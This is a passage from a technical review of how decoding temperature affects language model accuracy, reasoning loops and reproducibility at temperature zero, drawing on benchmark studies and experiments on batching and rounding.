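Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test. A program generated documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. 35 open models then answered questions about the documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, and any specific answer to those counted as fabrication.

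Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and the lowest fabrication rate in 47%. Roig takes the second figure as evidence that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but temperature zero was compared with the best of three other temperatures. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest rate only about 25% of the time. The 47% therefore looks mildly favourable to greedy decoding, though many of the 90 combinations involve the same models. Comparing zero with one temperature chosen in advance would be a fairer test.

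Accuracy varied little with temperature. With the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures for a model typically differed by about 2 points of overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Setting the temperature to zero won't fix a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which found 90% of the single-document facts that were present but fabricated answers to 53% of the questions about things that weren't.

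### Code and other exact output

Greedy decoding's largest lead over sampling in 2024 was on code, but several newer tests show no lead. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), models write a program, then repeatedly summarise it and rewrite it from the summary until it breaks. Across 13 models and five runs, they lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro wrote code to build 3D objects. Their results at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 were within one standard deviation of each other on every measure, although the smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7.

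Sampling should do the most harm in long coding tasks, because one malformed command can end an agent's work. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 agents on real software bugs. At temperature 1, the agents fixed 33% to 37% of 100 bugs under every sampling rule, including a nearly greedy one that usually kept just one candidate token. At temperature 2, the 9-billion-parameter model still fixed 51 bugs with the nearly greedy rule but none with top-p sampling, which typically allowed about 90,000 candidate tokens at each step, compared with two at temperature 1. The main experiments didn't include greedy decoding itself, but the results suggest that it would gain little at temperature 1.

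Greedy decoding can still be much more accurate when the output must be exactly right. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether models can write a nested formal expression as text and recover it. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, succeeded 35.7% of the time at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. Its success rate fell from 34.6% to 12.7% on expressions five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% on those two levels deep. This pattern is consistent with small errors building up over a long output.

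In *Scrouting* (2026), sampling won easily. A model searched a code repository for the files that another agent would need. Greedy decoding found the right files at a rate of 0.11 across 450 tasks, and a single sample at temperature 0.9 reached 0.31. The greedy searches weren't worse when they produced an answer:

| | Greedy | One sample at T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of searches that gave an answer | 0.213 | 0.718 |
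| Share of the right files found, when there was an answer | 0.517 | 0.426 |
| Overall score | 0.110 | 0.306 |

Greedy decoding gave better answers but usually gave none. Which decoder is more accurate therefore depends on how the test scores a missing answer.

### Mathematics

On GSM8K, the same ten models in La Rosa's tests averaged 81.0% with greedy decoding, 79.8% at temperature 0.7 and 78.7% at temperature 1. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) also found greedy decoding more accurate than sampling at temperature 0.8 for Qwen2.5 models on maths and code. It points out that greedy accuracy is useful for comparing training methods, because training that only sharpens each token's probabilities, without changing their order, can improve sampled answers but not greedy ones. Such sharpening may also explain part of greedy decoding's shrinking lead, since a sharper model makes fewer random mistakes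 when sampled.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that temperature hardly affected Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on maths, code and social reasoning. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. However, combining temperatures increased the share of AIME 2025 competition problems that the model solved at least once, from 60.0% at temperature 0.6 to 73.3% when successes at any temperature counted. The comparison with greedy decoding is weaker because temperature zero produced only one attempt per question.

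For some models that write long solutions, the advantage reverses:

| Model | Greedy | Sampling, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed to 2 bits per weight | 60.6% | 65.0% |

The first two rows come from *Beyond Sharpening* and the third from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026). Both papers link greedy decoding's lower accuracy to responses that loop or hit the length limit. Two of the models are tiny and the third is heavily compressed, so the gaps may be much smaller for a large reasoning model at full precision.

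### Chat and long writing

Song and colleagues found that six of seven models scored higher on AlpacaEval with sampling than with greedy decoding. They suggest that its requests are simpler than those in the other chat benchmarks, and that about half of them only ask for information. But for five of those six models, the difference was no more than about one standard deviation of the scores across sampled runs. Shi and colleagues also found a small advantage for sampling on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. Their chat model won 76.4% of comparisons when it used greedy decoding and slightly more with five of the six sampling methods, again with settings chosen after seeing the scores.

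An AI judge decides which response wins on AlpacaEval, so a lead this small could reflect the judge's bias towards a certain style. Song and colleagues found that penalising repeated words raised one model's score slightly, and they suspect that the judge favours concise answers. On the creative tasks in WildBench, which also uses an AI judge, greedy decoding and sampling scored within 0.2 points of each other for two models, but greedy decoding led by 8.2 points for Qwen2-7B.

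For long writing, Roush and colleagues again found little difference between sampling rules at temperature 1. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated 90% to 93% of responses to requests for at least 2,000 words as coherent and free of loops, whether the rule was nearly greedy or much looser. A second AI judge from a different company gave largely similar scores in a related test, but human readers might not agree with either.

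## Why do reasoning models get stuck in loops under greedy decoding?

Reasoning models loop because their reasoning often reaches a point where repeating an earlier step is more probable than any single new step. Greedy decoding then chooses the repeated step every time. The response usually continues until it reaches the length limit, and the user never gets an answer.

### What a loop looks like

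In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths competition. In one problem, the letters A to L are split into six pairs, each pair is written alphabetically as a two-letter word, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. Under greedy decoding, the model correctly counted the possible pairings. Then it explained over and over how to form a two-letter word, restated the question a few times, and finally repeated that the word is the sorted pair, until it ran out of tokens.

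A second problem asks how many eight-digit numbers use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made some progress on this one, but then made an algebra mistake which implied that the last digit had to be 0, which isn't one of the eight digits. It wrote that this was a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. It eventually got past that point, but then got stuck for good while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17.

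### Why greedy decoding can't get out

Each repetition slightly changes the text that determines a language model's next-token probabilities. This could change the top token, but it tends to make further repetition more probable, as Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that in most cases a single repeated sentence is enough to raise the probability of repeating it again. The effect may be stronger for sentences that were already probable, which is the kind that greedy decoding produces.

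Greedy decoding also keeps only one candidate text at a time. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) points out that it therefore has no alternative to switch to once a loop begins, so something external, such as a token limit, has to end the loop.

Suppose a model is repeating a 30-token passage and gives each token a probability of 0.99. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the whole passage 74% of the time, so on average it repeats the passage about three more times before a token differs. At a probability of 0.9999 per token, the average is about 330 repeats, or 10,000 tokens. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop in either case, and it wouldn't leave even if each token had a probability of only 0.51.

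Sampling therefore works best early in a loop. In both AIME examples, Pipis and colleagues found that the probabilities looked ordinary when the final loop began, and the top token's probability then rose towards 1. They also gave the unfinished text from the digit problem to QwQ-32B, the much larger model whose worked solutions OpenThinker3 had learned from. QwQ fixed the mistake in all five greedy attempts when it continued from the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five when it continued from the start of the final loop. Enough repetition in the existing text can make a model loop even if it would have avoided the loop on its own.

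### Which models loop

The main test ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with responses of up to 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Responses that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
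| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitating OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Looping became less common in all nine models as the temperature rose. Pipis and colleagues collected 20 responses per problem at each temperature, but at temperature zero most of those are near-copies. The figures in the table are therefore based on little more than 60 separate cases, and QwQ's 4% amounts to two or three problems.

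The researchers use a strict definition of a loop. When they counted any 10-token sequence that appeared 10 times, QwQ's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra responses they inspected were harmless, such as solutions that kept using the same formula. The strict definition probably misses some real loops, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake in different words.

Within each model family that had several sizes, larger models looped less. Size can't be the only cause, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters. Pipis and colleagues give more weight to the gap between QwQ and its students, the OpenThinker3 models. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so they attribute the extra looping to errors in what the students learned.

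If anything, the table is evidence against the idea that reward training causes loops. Most of these models learned to reason by imitation. QwQ, which learned by reinforcement learning, looped least, and a light round of reinforcement learning left Phi-4's rate about the same. Several ordinary chat models, including the original Phi-4, barely looped. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the content of reasoning examples matters, because it is full of restating, double-checking and starting again. A model that learns from such text learns that going back is normal.

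Hard problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, apparently because they often found and presented the answer, then kept writing that they would now produce it in plain text. They reached that stage more often on easy problems.

### When the way forward is hard to learn

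Real reasoning is too messy to show exactly how a learning error turns into a loop, so Pipis and colleagues built a small maze. A start point leads to a junction, where the path splits into five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a scrambled list of all the connections, and has to write out a route. The researchers trained a small Transformer (85 million parameters) from scratch on two million example walks. Each step in these walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3.

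Going back is easy to learn, because the prompt names the start point. Picking the right branch is hard, because it means tracing a path through the scrambled list. A model that can't tell the branches apart does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally among them. In general, if going back has probability p and there are n branches that look alike, the model learns

P(go back) = p, P(any one branch) = (1 − p) / n

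With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each branch has 0.14, so greedy decoding goes back even though the branches total 0.70. It then returns from the start to the junction, where the probabilities are much the same as before.

The trained Transformer behaved much like this. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Sampling raised accuracy only to about 20%, because the training examples never showed a second branch being tried after a wrong one. When the researchers added some exploration to the examples, sampling at temperature 1 reached the goal 72.25% of the time. That model's routes averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the right probabilities. Loops almost disappeared with shorter branches, which made the right branch easier to find.

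The letter-pair problem looks like a real case of this. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, which they used as a judge, found a useful new insight in one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's continuations and 34 of QwQ's. At temperature 1 the counts were 8 and 32. So the small model could make progress from that point, but rarely did.

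### Making the same mistake again

In another version of the maze, the walker chose a branch at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. Each of the five branches should therefore have a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the junction. The trained model came close, but it slightly preferred some branches and tended to prefer the same ones on the next visit. Under greedy decoding, that slight preference made the model take the same wrong branch repeatedly.

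The researchers then changed the training examples so that, on later visits to the junction, the walker's probability of taking a branch it had already tried was 0.1 lower, and the untried branches shared the difference. After one failed attempt, the tried branch had a probability of 0.1 and the other four had 0.225 each.

| | Greedy, original examples | Sampling, original examples | Greedy, changed examples |
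|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved | 44.43% | about 99% | 100% |
| Average number of visits to the most-visited branch | 11.84 | about 2.1 | 1 |

With the original examples, the model's top choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time. Its second choice stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never follows the second choice. So the model's earlier moves can't fully explain why its preferences persisted. With the changed examples, the top choice was different on every visit.

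Pipis and colleagues present this as a second kind of learning error, but a model with no error would do even worse here. If every branch had a probability of exactly 0.2, greedy decoding would break the tie by a fixed rule, take the same branch every time, and solve 20% of the mazes. Greedy decoding removes the random choices that the strategy in the original examples depends on, while the strategy in the changed examples also works without them.

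The two problems can also combine. In a maze with ten branches, the walker in the examples took the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong branches with probability 0.125. A model that can't tell the branches apart at first can still recognise one it has just tried. The best it can learn is to give that branch 0.125 and split the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, about 0.097 each. So the branch that just failed becomes the most probable choice. Greedy decoding solved 15.0% of these mazes, while sampling at temperature 1 solved 79.8%.

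A last experiment tested a possible source of the growing confidence inside a loop. In the maze where going back was the easy option, the researchers replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that went back and forth forever. This hardly affected the start of a response, but once the model had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again rose towards 1. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34 and accuracy halved to about 10%. Without those examples, the probability didn't rise, yet greedy decoding still looped, so growing confidence makes a loop harder to leave but isn't needed for one to start or continue.

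### What a higher temperature fixes

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because sampling gives the model a chance to escape a loop but doesn't change the underlying probabilities. They found signs of this in real models too. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer responses than QwQ, even though few of their responses looped.

How much this matters depends on how wrong the probabilities are. In the maze with a hard choice at the junction, sampled routes were 2.7 times as long as necessary. In the maze with random branches, sampled routes averaged 29.56 tokens, compared with 29.92 for the walks the model had learned from, so there was almost no error to correct.

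Training examples that steer away from repeated steps might be a better fix, but so far the evidence for them comes from the maze. Competition problems sometimes require going back to an idea that failed the first time, so a rule against revisiting ideas could do harm. The maze results come from a corrected version of the paper. A software error had affected the original runs, so the researchers retrained the models and changed some of their observations. Older copies therefore contain different numbers.

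### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

Loops can make a model look worse at maths than it is. On 300 maths problems, the two small models from *Beyond Sharpening* in the previous section scored far lower with greedy decoding than at temperature 0.6. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 92% of the greedy failures hit the length limit. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 63% of the greedy responses fell into repetition loops. The Qwen model is a maths base model, so its poor greedy score is weak evidence about models after reward training.

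One way to test whether the unfinished responses already contained enough to produce a right answer is to interrupt the model and make it answer. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, describes how to do this. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches a set length limit, the software adds a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying that time is short and it must answer now. The model then continues from there.

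For the small DeepSeek model, 54.8% of the greedy responses that hit the limit became correct when the researchers forced an answer at some point in the reasoning. If these shares apply to the same 300 problems, forced answers could raise greedy accuracy from 61.7% to about 81%. This is an upper bound because it assumes someone knows the best moment to interrupt. At temperature 0.6, forcing an answer at the limit raised the score from 73.3% to 80.2%, so sampling had also left many responses unfinished.

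Forcing an answer at the length limit also changes how much reinforcement learning appears to improve a model. Suppose a model works out the right answer to 80 problems out of 100, but on 10 of those it keeps checking its work until it hits the limit, so it scores 70. Training that only teaches it to stop sooner would raise its score to 80, even though it would solve no new problems. If the test forces an answer at the limit, the model scores 80 both before and after training.

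Something like this seems to have happened in *Beyond Sharpening*. After 60 steps of GRPO, the small DeepSeek model scored 1.0 to 5.5 points higher. With forced answers, the difference was between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so most of the measured gain apparently came from answering before the length limit. A second training method, aimed at responses that hit that limit, beat GRPO by 5.2 to 7.0 points in ordinary greedy tests and by almost nothing with forced answers.

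These results show that a score can rise a few points only because the model finishes more answers in time. They come from one very small model, a short training run and two random seeds, so they don't show that reinforcement learning in general teaches models only to finish. Finishing in time is still an improvement for anyone who pays for the tokens or waits for the answer.

A response can hit the token limit without looping. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K school maths problems with greedy decoding and changed only the limit. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were incomplete and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were incomplete and accuracy was 93.18%, so nearly all of the cut-off responses had just needed more room. Raising the limit is a simple first check for looping, because it lets a slow response finish but only makes a looping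 one longer.

### What developers recommend

Several developers tell users not to run their reasoning models at temperature zero:

| Model | Recommended temperature |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 to 0.7, preferably 0.6 |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek says its recommended temperature range prevents endless repetition and incoherent output, and the settings file supplied with its model, *generation_config.json*, makes sampling at 0.6 the default. Qwen's guide says "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in the reasoning mode and warns of endless repetitions and worse performance. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse results, especially on complex maths and reasoning.

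Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, puts the usual range of such recommendations at 0.6 to 1. DeepSeek seems to have moved up within that range, since Together AI, a company that hosts open models, says DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for its newer V4 Pro.

This advice fits the looping study, but the developers' pages don't include measurements of, for example, how often Gemini 3 loops at 0.3 or whether 0.6 is better for Qwen3 than 0.8. Temperature zero also doesn't always end in a loop. Arthur ran seven reasoning models with greedy decoding on short puzzles about everyday events, and all seven tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer. That would be surprising if most responses had run to the length limit.

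Some users say that Google's advice is wrong for code. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complains that at a temperature of 1.0 the model makes changes nobody asked for, removes logging and introduces bugs, and that 0.3 works far better. The post has no measurements and is about a different problem from looping. A low temperature could easily make small edits more predictable and also make long proofs more likely to loop.

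Lynchmark's *The Optimal Temperature for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.35* reports results from one developer's 231 automated JavaScript tests. Perfect scores clustered between 0 and 0.5, and the developer recommends 0.35 because it was the median of the best-scoring temperatures. But a temperature of 1.8 also scored perfectly and 0.6 did not. It's hard to think of a real effect of temperature that would produce that pattern, but chance easily could when 231 tests cover such a wide range. The developer also chose the best temperature after seeing the scores, which makes chance an even more likely explanation.

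*3DCodeBench* provides better evidence than either report, and it found that temperature made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash and Pro. This supports neither the claim that low temperatures are better for code nor the claim that they ruin it. Google's warning may well hold for harder reasoning, where the open models looped most.

In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, another forum post, a user reports that when they sent more than 100 requests at once, 3% to 5% got stuck in loops until they reached the token limit. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that two newer Gemini models, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature setting.

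## Does temperature zero give the same answer every time?

Temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request, especially on a server that many people share. Greedy decoding makes no random choices, but small differences in the server's arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. This surprises people because benchmark tests, AI judges and software checks commonly rely on the prompt and the decoder fully determining the output, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes.

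### How a rounding error changes an answer

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 10.0, 0.04 and 0.04. Working from left to right, it rounds 10.04 to 10.0, and adding the other 0.04 gives 10.0 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and 10.08 rounds to 10.1.

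Suppose this sum is the logit for "yes", and the logit for "no" is exactly 10.0. Exact arithmetic would give "yes" a 52% probability and "no" 48%. If the machine adds the small numbers first, greedy decoding picks "yes". If it adds from left to right, the two tokens tie, and greedy decoding picks whichever comes first in the vocabulary, which could be "no". The rest of the response can then be completely different.

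Exact ties like this are common in real models. Many models run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 maths problems, once in BF16 and once in FP16, another 16-bit format. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the outputs diverged.

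Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose the term "background temperature" for the randomness that remains at temperature zero. The comparison with temperature is loose, because raising the temperature increases every other token's probability relative to that of the most likely token, whereas rounding affects the choice only when the top tokens are almost tied.

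### Why other people's requests matter

Rounding doesn't explain why one machine would give two different answers, since the machine could add the numbers in the same order each time. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, and the order of addition can depend on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this is mostly not why answers differ, although it is a common explanation. The calculations that a language model uses to generate text almost never depend on which core finishes first. If a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, for example, the results are identical to the last bit.

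The article instead attributes the differences to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, organise each long sum according to the size of the batch. Each core can handle whole sums when the batch is large. That would leave many cores idle in a small batch, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. The kernels therefore lack "batch invariance", the property that the result for one request stays the same whatever the size of the batch.

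A server would give identical answers if it received the same requests in the same batches, but users can't control what other people send at the same time.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, and most of the variety came from differences later in the text.

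### Fixing the order of addition

To fix this, the company rewrote the kernels so that they always add numbers in the same order. For example, when a model attends to 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250, but use a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new kernel uses a fixed group size, such as 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical.

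The new kernels were slower. On a test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with improved attention code took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company hadn't put much work into speed, and later versions may be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the group built on this work for its SGLang model server.

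*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a more recent test. The model had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements, and quote the evidence. Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one GPU and sent it 70 prompts five times each, with eight senders working at once.

| | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
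|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose full output varied | 58 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Prompts whose verdict varied | 5 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

Batch invariance made the run take 18% longer. The table also shows that the wording varied on most prompts but the verdict rarely did, so the measured repeatability depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

*LLM-42* (2026) offers an alternative for servers where only some users need exact repeats. The server generates all text with the ordinary fast kernels. For requests that need repeatable output, it also periodically checks the text against a slower calculation done in a fixed order, and goes back to correct any mismatch.

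### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Rounding also affects reward training, even though its responses are sampled rather than decoded greedily. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves, so it may also affect performance at temperatures above zero.

In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the responses, and another, the trainer, computes the updates to the model. Basic versions of the method assume that both programs give each token the same probability. If their kernels differ, the model is in effect trained on text from a slightly different model, which researchers call off-policy training.

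The error can grow with response length. If the trainer's probability for each token were 0.1% higher than the sampler's, its probability for a 4,096-token response would be about 60 times higher. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so the usual gap is much smaller. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies a sample's effect on training by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's.

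Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on maths problems:

| Training run | KL between sampler and trainer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Rose to a spike | Reward collapsed partway through |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Trained smoothly |
| Identical arithmetic | 0 | Trained smoothly |

The KL here measures the numerical mismatch between two copies of the same model, not distance from the reference model. There was only one run of each kind, so the comparison is weak evidence about how often training collapses. It also gives no clear reason to accept the overhead of identical arithmetic if importance weighting already keeps training stable.

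### Different GPUs and number formats

Batch-invariant kernels on one type of GPU don't guarantee the same answer on another. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models under greedy decoding on two sets of maths problems, using three types of Nvidia GPU. In the table, the "different GPUs" columns give the share of problems where the three GPUs didn't all give the same output, and the "same GPU" columns give the share of repeated runs whose outputs differed because the batch changed.

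| Model | GSM8K, different GPUs | GSM8K, same GPU | MATH-500, different GPUs | MATH-500, same GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89% | 19% | 93% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% | 17% | 80% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 6% | 84% | 18% |

Near-ties are rare, but a long response has many chances to contain one. At about 1% of tokens, the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other. Changing the GPU typically moved the gap between them by 0.063, which is more than the gap itself at about 0.6% of tokens. Only half of those shifts narrow the gap, so the chance that the top token changes is about 0.3% per token. The chance of at least one change is then 27% for a 100-token response and 96% for a 1,000-token one. Cooper and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation, which typically predicted about 1.5 times the measured rates.

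Reward training could therefore make a model's answers more or less repeatable. A model with more concentrated probabilities should have fewer near-ties, but a model trained to write thousands of tokens of reasoning has many more chances for one to occur.

More precise arithmetic makes flips much rarer. With 32-bit calculations, no more than 0.51% of problems had different outputs on different GPUs. But Cooper and colleagues found that the number of flips falls only in proportion to the rounding errors, so some will remain unless the GPUs' results agree exactly. Their method makes every GPU add in the same order in the layers that do most of the computation. With this method, only one problem across all the tests still had different outputs. The difference came from a single near-tied token, and the final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

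They also found a cause of differing outputs that is unrelated to hardware. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a test ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and the outputs differed on up to 37.6% of problems that would otherwise have matched.

Changing the number format has effects as large as changing the GPU. Across the six models Du and colleagues tested, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different greedy outputs in BF16 and FP16. On GSM8K, 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. When the same model wrote code, its programs were identical in only 26.2% of cases but had the same test result in 97.6%.

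### Cached prefixes and compressed models

Many servers save time by reusing calculations when a new request starts with text they have already processed. This is especially useful for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on 80 multi-step tasks that required a model to call software tools. The server handled one request at a time with greedy decoding, so batching couldn't cause variation.

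When the server did not reuse saved calculations from earlier requests, repeated runs matched on every token in all ten configurations tested. Turning reuse on changed what the model did in 36% to 91% of the tasks, presumably because the server then did the remaining arithmetic in a different order. When the researchers restored the saved calculations to the same state before each run, the output repeated exactly, but it still differed from the output without reuse. The server was therefore deterministic, but its output depended on earlier requests as well as the current one.

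Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, made the problem worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, reuse changed 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits per weight and 82.5% at about 4 bits. The main cause seems to be the special arithmetic for compressed weights rather than a rise in near-ties, which became only about 1.2 times as common. Running the 4-bit weights through the ordinary 16-bit kernels brought the share of changed tasks back to around the 16-bit level.

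In a separate test on school maths, reuse corrected some answers and made others wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A benchmark score could therefore stay the same while individual users got different results.

### What users of commercial services see

Suzuki also sent the 70 medical-device prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, for a total of fourteen combinations. Five runs on each of two days produced at least one changed verdict in twelve of the fourteen. However, eight combinations rejected temperature zero and four ignored it, so most of this variation isn't evidence about greedy decoding.

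Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero. Its output varied within a day on 31 of the 70 prompts when run through Anthropic's own service, and its verdict varied on 4. With the same version and settings on Amazon Bedrock, its output varied on 2 prompts and its verdict on none. Suzuki also cites work by Rover and colleagues on five providers, in which repeated temperature-zero outputs from two models were identical only 22% of the time on average.

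Mixture-of-experts models have another possible cause of variation. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Two experts can be nearly tied, just as two tokens can, so a rounding error can change which one handles the token. Some systems also limit each expert's workload, so other users' requests can affect the choice. Hydari and Iqbal list these load effects among the things a seed usually can't control in a managed service. These effects don't always change the output, though. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts, and fixing the kernels was enough to make all its responses identical.

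Providers can also change a model without changing its name. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every run on a given day, but one or two verdicts were different the next day. Two of its full outputs differed 1% to 9% of the time when they came from the same day, and 18% to 52% of the time when they came from different days. Either a model update or a change of hardware would explain this.

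Ordinary variation between runs can also look like a model update when the runs are on different days. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) re-sent 100 identical requests after at least a day, and only 78 produced the same ranking. In a follow-up, typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the extra day made almost no difference.

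### What this does to research results

Economists and other researchers now use language models to turn text into data, for example by scoring how optimistic a company report sounds. *Randomness In Large Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, uses models to classify the sentiment of corporate filings and traces how variation in the classifications affects later regressions. They identify four sources of variation: deliberate sampling, unannounced model updates, rounding and expert routing. Temperature zero removes only the first. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement.

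A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with another. Random errors in a score used to predict something else usually make the relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors are independent of everything else,

expected slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. If errors make up 20% of the total variance, the estimated slope is only 80% of the true one. Averaging five runs with independent errors would raise that to 95%. But averaging five identical greedy runs wouldn't help at all, because they would repeat the same errors.

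Switching models can change results more than rerunning the same one. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compared models from several providers on thirteen measures of corporate text. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52, and the choice of model affected the size, sign and statistical significance of regression results. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026), three models rated the same work tasks for exposure to AI. Depending on the model, the estimated county-level effect ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant. Differences between models overstate the effect of rounding alone, but an unannounced update could have a similar effect if the new version scores text differently.

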